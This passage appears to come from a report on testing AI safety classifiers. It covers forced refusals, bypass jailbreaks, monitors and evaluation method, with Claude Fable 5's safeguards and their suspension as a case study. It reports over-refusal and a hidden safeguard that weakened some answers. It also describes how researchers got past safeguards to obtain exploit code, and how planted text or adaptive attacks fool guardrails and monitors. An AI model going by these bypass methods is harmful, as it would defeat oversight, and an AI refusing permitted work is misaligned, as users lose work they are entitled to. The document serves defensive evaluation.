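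Real scores don't follow bell curves, and the two attackers rarely have equal influence, since a jailbreaker usually writes the whole prompt and a third party only a fragment. These differences change the percentages, but lowering the threshold still makes the filter easier to turn against its users. If the classifier and the attacker's text stay the same, the filter blocks every request at the lower threshold that it blocked at the higher one.

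### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said in its launch post that it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively to release it quickly. Classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another) to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also released the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

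That figure is hard to compare with the rates in earlier sections because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and the classifiers treated each independently, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The reported figure also includes correct hand-overs, and it averages over users who never ask about biology and users who ask about almost nothing else.

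The safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, was much larger than on any earlier Claude model. In July, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories to explain which ones fell within that margin.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
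| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, bug bounties | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, reverse-engineering malware | Allow, though the safety margin causes some false blocks |

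The margin is also meant to limit the harm from small jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that someone who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary usually reaches only requests that were unlikely to do harm. In the model above, a typical harmful request has a score of 4. A bypass attacker must lower that score by 2 to pass a threshold of 2, but by 3 to pass a threshold of 1.

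Users noticed the margin immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch, and the service passed the question to the weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer, but the article calls the filters "almost certainly stricter" than those on any other leading model. In the guest post *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that such safeguards block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

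Most of the anger in the first two days concerned a different safeguard, the hidden one that weakened answers about language-model research. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe visible ones, so those have to be robust. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. In the model, an attacker who can't see which attempts trigger the filter has more trouble learning how to lower a score, so the operator can set a higher threshold. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

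### The suspension and the replacement classifier

Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone three days after the launch. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the safeguards with prompts that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

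While Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. It reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little or nothing new, which the capability-gain rule in Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is designed to detect. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the comparison is sensible, and others could repeat it with the same report.

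Anthropic regarded the behaviour that the Amazon researchers had reported as routine defensive work, but it nevertheless trained a new classifier to block it. The classifier blocks their specific technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. This is the clearest real example of the trade-off in the model, because making one bypass much harder led to more false flags for programmers who had nothing to do with it.

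The suspension was a much larger loss of service than any false block in this case. No one attacked the availability of Fable 5, but a report of a bypass led to a government response that left every user without the model for 19 days. A developer that expects a similar response to the next jailbreak has a reason to keep its safety margin wide, largely apart from the harm the jailbreak could cause.

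### What an 85% reduction leaves open

On 7 August, Anthropic released a retrained biology classifier for Fable 5, which reduced biology hand-overs by about 85% in its tests. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution (its list of permitted and restricted content) to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and generated new training data. Anthropic defended its earlier broad filter by saying the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Fable 5 still hands over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

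The announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the change. Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without those rates, an outsider can't tell whether the company improved the classifier or mostly accepted more misses.

Those two possibilities are very different in the model. At the strict threshold of 0.33, the filter wrongly blocks 37% of harmless requests and misses 1.5% of harmful ones under a bypass attack. The operator wants to cut false blocks by 85%, to about 5.6% of harmless requests.

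- If the operator only raises the threshold, to about 1.59, misses under attack rise from 1.5% to 18%.
- If the operator also retrains the classifier, so that the means are about 5.3 apart instead of 4, misses under attack stay at 1.5%.

Both operators could report the same 85% figure. Anthropic's description of new rules and new training data suggests that its actual change at least partly improved how well the filter separates harmful from harmless requests, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving to allow more requests.

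Some reductions come from a third source, a change in what the developer allows. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the model's successor, reports that its newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. This is partly because users may now have the model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A request that was correctly blocked in July could therefore be allowed in September without any improvement in the classifier's judgement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same change as roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users, a slightly different measure because interventions include correct blocks.

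Anthropic says in its documentation for Fable 5.1 that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This finding is reassuring about the worst bypasses, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that get through.

### Did the wide margin help forced-refusal attackers?

The false blocks on Fable 5 were over-refusals, not forced refusals. The users wrote the requests themselves, and none of these accounts mentions a third party who planted text to get them blocked. The episode shows how a company comes to choose a strict filter and how that choice hurts its users, but it is not direct evidence of how easily an attacker could have exploited the filter.

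A stricter filter may be easier for an attacker to set off without being noticed. If a filter reacts to a question as ordinary as "What is protein?", a planted passage need not mention anything alarming to trigger it. The weapons text in the 2026 malware was easy to find because it looked out of place. A few lines of textbook biology in a software manual would attract much less attention. This is only an inference, and a passage buried in a long document may affect a classifier much less than a short question does.

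An attacker could have done little further harm to biologists, because Fable 5 already handed almost all their queries to Opus 4.8 at launch, but programmers had far more to lose. A forced hand-over is also less harmful than a forced refusal because Opus 4.8 is still a capable model, except for people who need the stronger model to finish a task.

Experiments on other filters provide only limited evidence. Later versions of Llama Guard were easier to force into blocking than the first one, as we would expect if Meta had made them stricter. But the versions also differ in their underlying models and training data, so we can't tell whether strictness caused the difference. Cunningham and colleagues show that a filter can be harder to bypass without being stricter. Their exchange classifier refused less real traffic than the older design and had fewer serious vulnerabilities per query, as we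 would expect from a classifier that better separates harmful content from harmless content. However, its attackers were looking for bypasses, so the result doesn't show how easily someone could have forced it to block harmless requests.

Lowering the score at which a classifier blocks content almost certainly makes it easier to turn against its users, because an attacker doesn't have to raise a harmless message's score as much to get it blocked. The most direct test would be to run both kinds of attack on one classifier at every threshold, changing nothing else. If a filter is made stricter by retraining, the effect depends on whether the training also taught it to ignore irrelevant text. Broader training could make the filter easier to turn against its users if it led the classifier to associate more harmless wording with harm.

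### Verified access for professionals

A classifier's only input is text, and some harmful requests look the same as harmless ones. Anthropic makes this point about high-risk dual use. A penetration tester and a criminal may both ask for help breaking into a server. They differ in who they are and whether the server's owner has agreed, so if their requests are identical, no threshold can separate them. Verified access adds the missing information by checking the user, and then applies looser safeguards to those who pass.

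Anthropic runs several such programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the model, the company's most capable for cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available to vetted organisations. Security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for advanced cyber capabilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and other models. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers biologists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

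In the model, verified access means a threshold of 1 for the public and 3 for verified users. The higher threshold cuts false blocks among verified users from 15.9% to 0.1%. If a third party plants text in verified users' documents, the filter blocks 6.7% of those users' harmless requests instead of 69.1%. Verified access therefore also makes refusals harder to force, even though it doesn't remove or change the planted text.

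But in this example, a bypass attacker who gets hold of a verified account would succeed 69.1% of the time instead of 6.7%. The safety of the looser safeguards depends on the vetting, the security of the accounts and the honesty of the account holders. A verified user's agent also has less protection against the harmful instructions that planted text can contain.

The June suspension is an argument for knowing who the users are. Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. Only selected organisations had been using Mythos 5, and the government approved its return to some of them, all in the US, on 26 June, five days before the public could use Fable 5 again.

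Verification helps people with a legitimate purpose less if they are without institutional backing, since a hobbyist is unlikely to qualify for a programme designed for security teams. In November 2026, users of two programming tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, complained of warnings and refusals when they tried to reverse-engineer devices they owned, such as smart televisions. One said that OpenAI had banned his account. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* quotes an OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, who called the Codex blocks largely accidental and said that the company was fixing them. These individual complaints don't establish how often such blocks occur.

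Some of these users leave. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that the restrictions were pushing him to invest in his own hardware and in other models. He has used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A provider that counts only the harm its filter prevents will overlook this loss of users, and will also overlook that people with harmful aims can switch to an open-weight model just as easily, where the provider's classifier can't stop them.

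### Second-stage checks

A second check can correct the first one's false blocks before they reach the user. Claude Opus 5 uses a probe followed by a second model, much like the production system of Cunningham and colleagues. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 hands over cyber requests less often than Fable 5 does. The difference can't be attributed to the second check alone, because Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.

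Whether a second check helps against attackers depends on whether the same text influences both checks. Suppose the first check uses the strict threshold of 1, the second uses 2, and they make errors independently. The service blocks a request only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The table compares this setup with a single check at a threshold of 2.

| Arrangement | False blocks under attack | Misses under attack |
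|---|---:|---:|
| One check | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Two checks, and the attack moves both scores | 21.3% | 35.5% |
| Two checks, and the attack moves only the first score | 1.6% | 8.8% |

When the attack moves both scores, the second check lowers false blocks but lets more harmful requests through, much as a higher threshold would. When the attack moves only the first score, both kinds of error fall sharply. These figures depend on the two classifiers making independent errors. Classifiers trained on similar data would probably make many of the same mistakes, which would shrink the benefit.

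An operator should therefore choose a second check that differs from the first in what it reads or how it works. Two language models that both read a planted passage about weapons may both react to it. A check that reads only the user's question can't be affected by that passage, though it would miss a harmful instruction hidden there. The sandbox in the earlier section was a good second check for the malware scanners because it runs a program instead of reading it.

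### Monitors that flag without blocking

Another way to ease the trade-off is to use a monitor that flags conversations for review without blocking them. If it flags a harmless conversation, the user still gets an answer, so the operator can give the monitor a lower threshold than the blocking classifier.

With a blocking threshold of 3 and a flagging threshold of 1, a forced-refusal attacker in the model can get only 6.7% of harmless requests blocked. The attack gets another 62.5% flagged, but the users who sent them notice nothing. A bypass attacker gets 69.1% of harmful requests answered, but the monitor flags most of those, and only 6.7% of harmful requests are neither blocked nor flagged. By the time the monitor flags a request, the attacker already has the answer. That may be tolerable if the misuse takes weeks of requests, because the provider can close the account in that time. But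 a monitor can't replace blocking for the most dangerous subjects, where a single answer could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic's self-assessment system is a monitor of this kind. The company has run it since June and described it publicly in October 2026. On Fable 5, it flags only 78% of the conversations flagged by a classifier that uses more computation, but 94% of the high-priority ones, according to Business Today. Each assessment takes about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computation, according to ABP Live, an Indian news site.

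The low cost and low false-positive rate make it practical to monitor a large share of traffic, and a long record can reveal patterns that a single exchange does not. According to ABP Live, in August the system flagged more than 100,000 instances of child-abuse material from a single customer, whom Anthropic then reported to the authorities. One false flag would matter little in such a review, because the evidence comes from many flagged exchanges.

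Self-assessment is much weaker against people who try to evade it. In an internal cybersecurity test where it was the only safeguard, attackers succeeded 54% of the time, according to ABP Live. It did better than no safeguard but worse than real-time blocking. The 78% detection rate doesn't predict the result of such a test because it comes from traffic in which most people weren't trying to fool the monitor.

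Claude labels the conversation after reading everything in it, including documents other people wrote, so planted text might also cause it to flag a harmless conversation. The published figures, including the 1% false-positive rate, don't include a test of this. The user would still keep the answer, so an attacker would have little reason to try. But Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for investigation, so a successful attacker could get a stranger's private conversations stored for longer and fill the review queue with harmless ones.

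## How should a guardrail be tested against both attacks?

A tester should send a guardrail harmful and harmless requests, with and without an attacker, while the threshold stays fixed. This gives four results.

| | No attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Misses: the share of plainly worded requests that it lets through | Misses under attack: the share it lets through once a bypass attacker has disguised them |
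| Harmless requests | False blocks: the share of ordinary requests that it stops | False blocks under attack: the share it stops once a third party has added text to them |

Both columns should use the same underlying requests, so that the tester can see which ones changed from allowed to blocked and attribute only those blocks to the attacker.

All four results must also come from the same version of the guardrail, with the same threshold, policy and surrounding software. In the previous section's model, a threshold of 1 gave 6.7% misses and 69.1% false blocks under attack, and a threshold of 3 gave the reverse. A developer who took the lower figure from each threshold could publish 6.7% for both errors, although neither threshold produces that result.

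A defence can also improve one result by worsening another. This happened with both jailbreak defences that Zhang and colleagues tried against forced refusals, one of which makes random changes to each request. Wang and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, SmoothLLM, against nine jailbreak methods on the assistant Llama-3-8B. It cut the success rate from 13% to 2% for an attack that adds a computer-optimised string to the request, but raised it from 22.7% to 89.3% for one that spreads the request over several turns. On average, the attacks succeeded more often with the defence (30.3%) than without it (23.7%).

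### Who attacks, and with what text

The two attacks should be tested with different assumptions about what the attacker can write. An attacker trying to get past the guardrail can usually write the whole conversation. To test forced refusals, the tester should list every place where outsiders' text reaches the guardrail, such as web pages, uploaded files and shared support tickets, and plant text only there.

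This restriction can greatly change the result. The first version of Llama Guard blocked 96.3% of harmless requests when Zhang and colleagues could add any text at the end. It blocked 39.3% when they could insert only English words that were not on a list of toxic words, and only at a random place. The second figure is a better guide for a service where outsiders can write only inside documents.

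The tester should also report results separately according to how much the attacker knows about the guard. Shi and colleagues' altered pictures usually worked on the guard they were made for but rarely on any other, so an average of the two results would not reflect how well any real attacker would do.

### Attempt budget and adaptation

A forced-refusal attacker is limited by how much work they can put into the content beforehand and how many places they can plant it. Shi and colleagues studied the first limit by altering a harmless picture so that the guard processes it much as it does a set of unsafe ones. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one unsafe picture to imitate, 82% with 50, and 85% with 100. A test that used only one picture would have understated the success rate by more than half, while the small gain from 50 to 100 suggests that more pictures would add little. Testers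 should report results at several levels of attacker effort.

Testers could put a price on forcing a refusal, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does for a jailbreak. An operator could then compare that price with what a competitor or a malware author might gain from forcing one.

Testers should develop their attacks against the guardrail in its final form, because a fixed set of old attacks shows only whether the developer has dealt with those. They should also report the worst result next to the average, because a real attacker would use the method that works. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, had the lowest average attack success rate of the guardrails. When it screened prompts, the nine attacks succeeded 13.5% of the time on average, but one of them, X-Teaming, succeeded 92% of the time. X-Teaming uses several cooperating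 models to plan a conversation and revise it in response to the assistant's replies. Adaptation alone doesn't explain its success, since two other adaptive attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time.

If the developer then changes the guardrail to stop X-Teaming, the tester has to measure all four results again and let both attackers search again from scratch.

### Requests the attacker has not seen

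Testers should measure a forced-refusal attack on requests that were not used to develop it. Shi and colleagues compared their method with an older one, MLLM-Refusal, on the version of Llama Guard 3 that accepts images. On the requests used to develop the altered pictures, their method succeeded 98.9% of the time and MLLM-Refusal 96.5%. On new, realistic requests, their method succeeded 82.8% of the time and MLLM-Refusal 68.7%. Testing only on the original requests would have made the older attack look almost as good as the newer one, and much more dangerous than it was.

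The same rule applies to bypass attacks that supposedly work on a whole subject, and to the choice of threshold. If an operator picks the threshold that gives the best results on one set of requests, the guardrail will perform better on that set than on other requests.

A four-result test should keep harmless requests that the guard blocks even without the attack, because their share of the harmless requests tested is the guard's ordinary false-block rate. Shi and colleagues replaced such requests.

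### Checking the judge

A guardrail classifier's verdict needs no interpretation, but someone has to decide whether an assistant's reply gives useful help with something harmful, or whether it is a refusal. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the replies to jailbreaks from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. A lower threshold could have raised every success rate they report.

A judge may also be more accurate on some attacks than on others. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, which presents a method they developed for MLCommons. Some attacks change the form of the answer, for instance by encoding it, and this can cause errors even in a judge that is accurate on ordinary replies. A model's apparent robustness may then partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

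People should therefore check a separate sample of replies for each attack and each of the four results, preferably without seeing the judge's labels. If the judge labels only a few replies as successful bypasses, they can check all of them.

### Confidence limits

If every attack fails in n independent trials, the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that solves

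(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the true success rate could still be about 1%. If 30 succeed, it is probably between 7% and 14%.

The calculation assumes independent trials, and tests of planted text often break that assumption. Suppose a tester writes ten passages, tries each on 30 harmless requests and gets no false blocks. That makes 300 trials, but only ten passages. If each passage affects all 30 requests in much the same way, the test provides little evidence about an eleventh passage. Even if all ten passages fail to cause a false block, the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

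Measuring the rate of ordinary false blocks takes much larger samples because good guardrails make so few. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs to run about 6,000 harmless requests without a block. Harmless requests are easy to collect, so a small sample is hard to justify.

The limit applies to human checks too. If people examine 300 of the 10,000 bypass attempts that the judge marked as failed and find no mistakes, the full set could still contain about 100 successful ones.

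### Two invented guardrails

The four results rarely show that one guardrail is better for everyone. The two guardrails and all the costs below are invented.

| Invented guardrail | Misses | Misses under attack | False blocks | False blocks under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2% | 10% | 0.5% | 90% |
| B | 2% | 20% | 0.5% | 15% |

Guardrail A would rank first in a test that left out the last column, because the two guardrails perform equally well without an attacker and A misses half as many disguised requests as the other.

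Suppose that in each million requests, a service receives 1,000 disguised harmful requests and 2,000 harmless requests with planted text. The cost of both attacks is

1,000 × misses under attack × cost of a miss + 2,000 × false blocks under attack × cost of a false block

On a public chatbot, a miss gives a stranger harmful help, which the operator counts as a $500 loss. A false block annoys a user, who can rephrase or look elsewhere, and costs $1. With guardrail A, the total cost is 1,000 × 0.10 × $500 + 2,000 × 0.90 × $1, or $51,800.

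In an automated file scanner, the guardrail protects the language model that examines each file. A missed attack costs only $5, because the model's reply goes to software and no attacker can read it. A false block leaves a file without a verdict, so an analyst has to examine it at a cost of $20.

| Service | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false block | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
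| Public chatbot | $500 | $1 | $51,800 | $100,300 |
| File scanner | $5 | $20 | $36,500 | $7,000 |

The chatbot's operator should choose A and the scanner's operator should choose B. With these numbers of attacks, A is better whenever a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false block. But if harmless requests with planted text became more than about 67 times as common as disguised harmful ones, B would be better even for the chatbot.

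The scanner's costs apply only if it fails closed. If it failed open, 1,800 files would reach users unexamined with A and 300 with B. One piece of malware among them could cost far more than an analyst's time.

The calculation should also include each guardrail's results without an attacker. If B wrongly blocked one more ordinary file in 1,000 than A, the scanner's operator would pay about $20,000 more for analysts per million files, which would cancel two thirds of B's $29,500 advantage.

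Some misses, such as letting through detailed help with a biological weapon, could cause harm that no one can sensibly quantify. In those cases, an operator could set a maximum rate of misses under attack and compare false blocks only among the guardrails that meet it.

### Testing the whole pipeline

A guardrail's own error rates may be a poor guide to how the service around it performs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an early version of Llama Guard that screened prompts blocked 29.6% of attacks. But 22.7% of attacks obtained a harmful answer with the guardrail, compared with 23.7% without it. Llama Guard must mostly have stopped attacks that the assistant would have refused anyway.

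Other protections may also stop an attack that the guardrail misses. Anthropic says in its draft severity framework that it combines classifiers with access controls, the model's own safety training and monitoring after the fact. Testers should therefore measure the four results twice, once for the guardrail alone and once for the complete service. The first measurement helps the developer find the fault, and the second shows what users and attackers would experience.

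For forced refusals, a test of the complete service has to continue after the block. The tester should record at least the following.

- **What the software does with a refusal.** It may retry, switch to another model, hold the item for a second check or treat the refusal as approval. For a file scanner, the tester should plant a decoy in a harmless test file and in a file that the scanner would normally catch, then see whether each one reaches the user.
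- **How long the block lasts.** After the refusal, the tester sends an ordinary request in the same conversation, then in a new one, then from another user's account. Zhou and colleagues found that text planted to slow down a guardrail could affect later sessions of a coding agent and other agents that shared the guardrail. A test of one request at a time would have missed both effects.
- **What it takes to recover.** The tester deletes the planted text and checks whether the service works again. If a copy remains in the agent's memory or a stored summary, deleting the original document won't help.
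- **Who finds out.** The user should learn that the service blocked the request, and a person at the company should get an alert when refusals rise. The alert should identify the document or message that caused them. Otherwise, the company may spend days looking for a fault in the guardrail.

Each of these outcomes can differ between two services that use the same guardrail at the same threshold, so a company that buys a guardrail can't rely on the guardrail's developer for this part of the test.

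### What current evaluations report

Wang and colleagues' survey has one of the broader frameworks of 2025, covering security, efficiency and utility. It measures security by the pass-guardrail rate and the attack success rate, efficiency by the extra delay and memory use, and utility by the false-positive rate. The researchers measured false positives on 805 general requests and 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, with no attacker involved.

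No guardrail was best on every measure. Meta's Prompt Guard had the best average score across the measures, even though it let through 59.7% of the attacks. Its small size and speed made up for its weak detection. Averaging the four results would hide weaknesses in the same way, so testers should report each result separately.

Other evaluations concentrate on misses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories, mainly to measure how much worse the models are at detecting sophisticated attacks than openly harmful requests. Maple and colleagues run each harmful prompt twice, first plain and then disguised, which suits half of the four-result test. They exclude text planted by third parties.

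The table shows which of the four results the main tests in several of these works measure.

| Work | Misses | Misses under attack | False blocks | False blocks under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maple and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, with defences | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

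None of them measures all four. Zhang and colleagues come closest in their tests of the two defences, but they didn't check whether jailbreaks became easier. They call resistance to forced false positives a new dimension in evaluating safeguards. So far, this resistance is covered mainly in papers about the attack.

Official guidance also focuses on misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which UK AISI published in February 2025, proposes five steps for developers:

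1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must withstand.
2. List the safeguards, including any that control who gets access and any that keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, partly from outside testers.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

None of the five steps measures how often the safeguards block harmless requests, with or without an attacker. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute added an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces it, is also about safeguards against misuse. That focus fits the institute's purpose, and the five steps would need few changes to cover forced refusals. For example, a developer could state in the first step that no outsider should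 be able to block more than a certain share of harmless requests.

The refusal rates that developers publish for harmless requests don't involve an attacker either. Anthropic runs a programme in which it asks outside researchers to find potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, so they too look for attacks that get past the filters.

The severity scales have the same gap. Anthropic's draft and the Frontier Model Forum's proposal both start from capability gain, and a forced refusal that only denies service provides none. 0DIN's scale rates a technique partly by how dangerous its output is, and a refusal contains nothing dangerous. A scale for forced refusals would have to start from the loss of service instead. It could measure what share of requests fail, how many people they affect, how long recovery takes and how much access the attacker needs.

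### The case against a standard test

The attacker often needs access that few people have, such as control of the victim's prompt template or the parameters of the exact guard in use. A company whose guardrail runs only on its own servers, and whose assistant reads only what the user types, might learn little from testing the guardrail against planted text.

Testers' time is also limited. Skilled testers who spend a week trying to force refusals have less time to look for jailbreaks, and a missed jailbreak in biology could do far more harm than a blocked chat. A developer with one team of testers could reasonably prioritize bypass attacks.

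But some attackers don't need special access. In the attack by Li and colleagues, the attacker only has to add one document to a collection that accepts contributions, as Wikipedia and Reddit do. The test string that stopped Claude was in Anthropic's public documentation, and the malware writers only had to put a comment in their own file. Whether an attacker needs prior access depends on the service, so a test that is useful for one service may not be worth the time for another.

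Adding this test also takes less work than running a second, separate evaluation. A developer that already measures ordinary false blocks has the harmless requests and the baseline, so it only needs to develop the planted text and run the requests again. A simpler version could reuse published attacks. If they succeed, the developer has found a real weakness, though their failure would be little evidence that the guardrail is robust.

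Another risk is that developers will loosen their guardrails to get a better score for false blocks under attack. This is a reason to publish the four results together, measured at the same threshold, so that readers can see the resulting rise in misses.

A sensible rule would be to run the full test by default on services that read outsiders' text and act on the result, such as malware scanners, agents with web access and assistants that search shared documents. The operator of a chatbot that reads only its user's messages could skip the planted-text test and spend the time on jailbreaks, but would need to run the skipped test before adding web search or file uploads.
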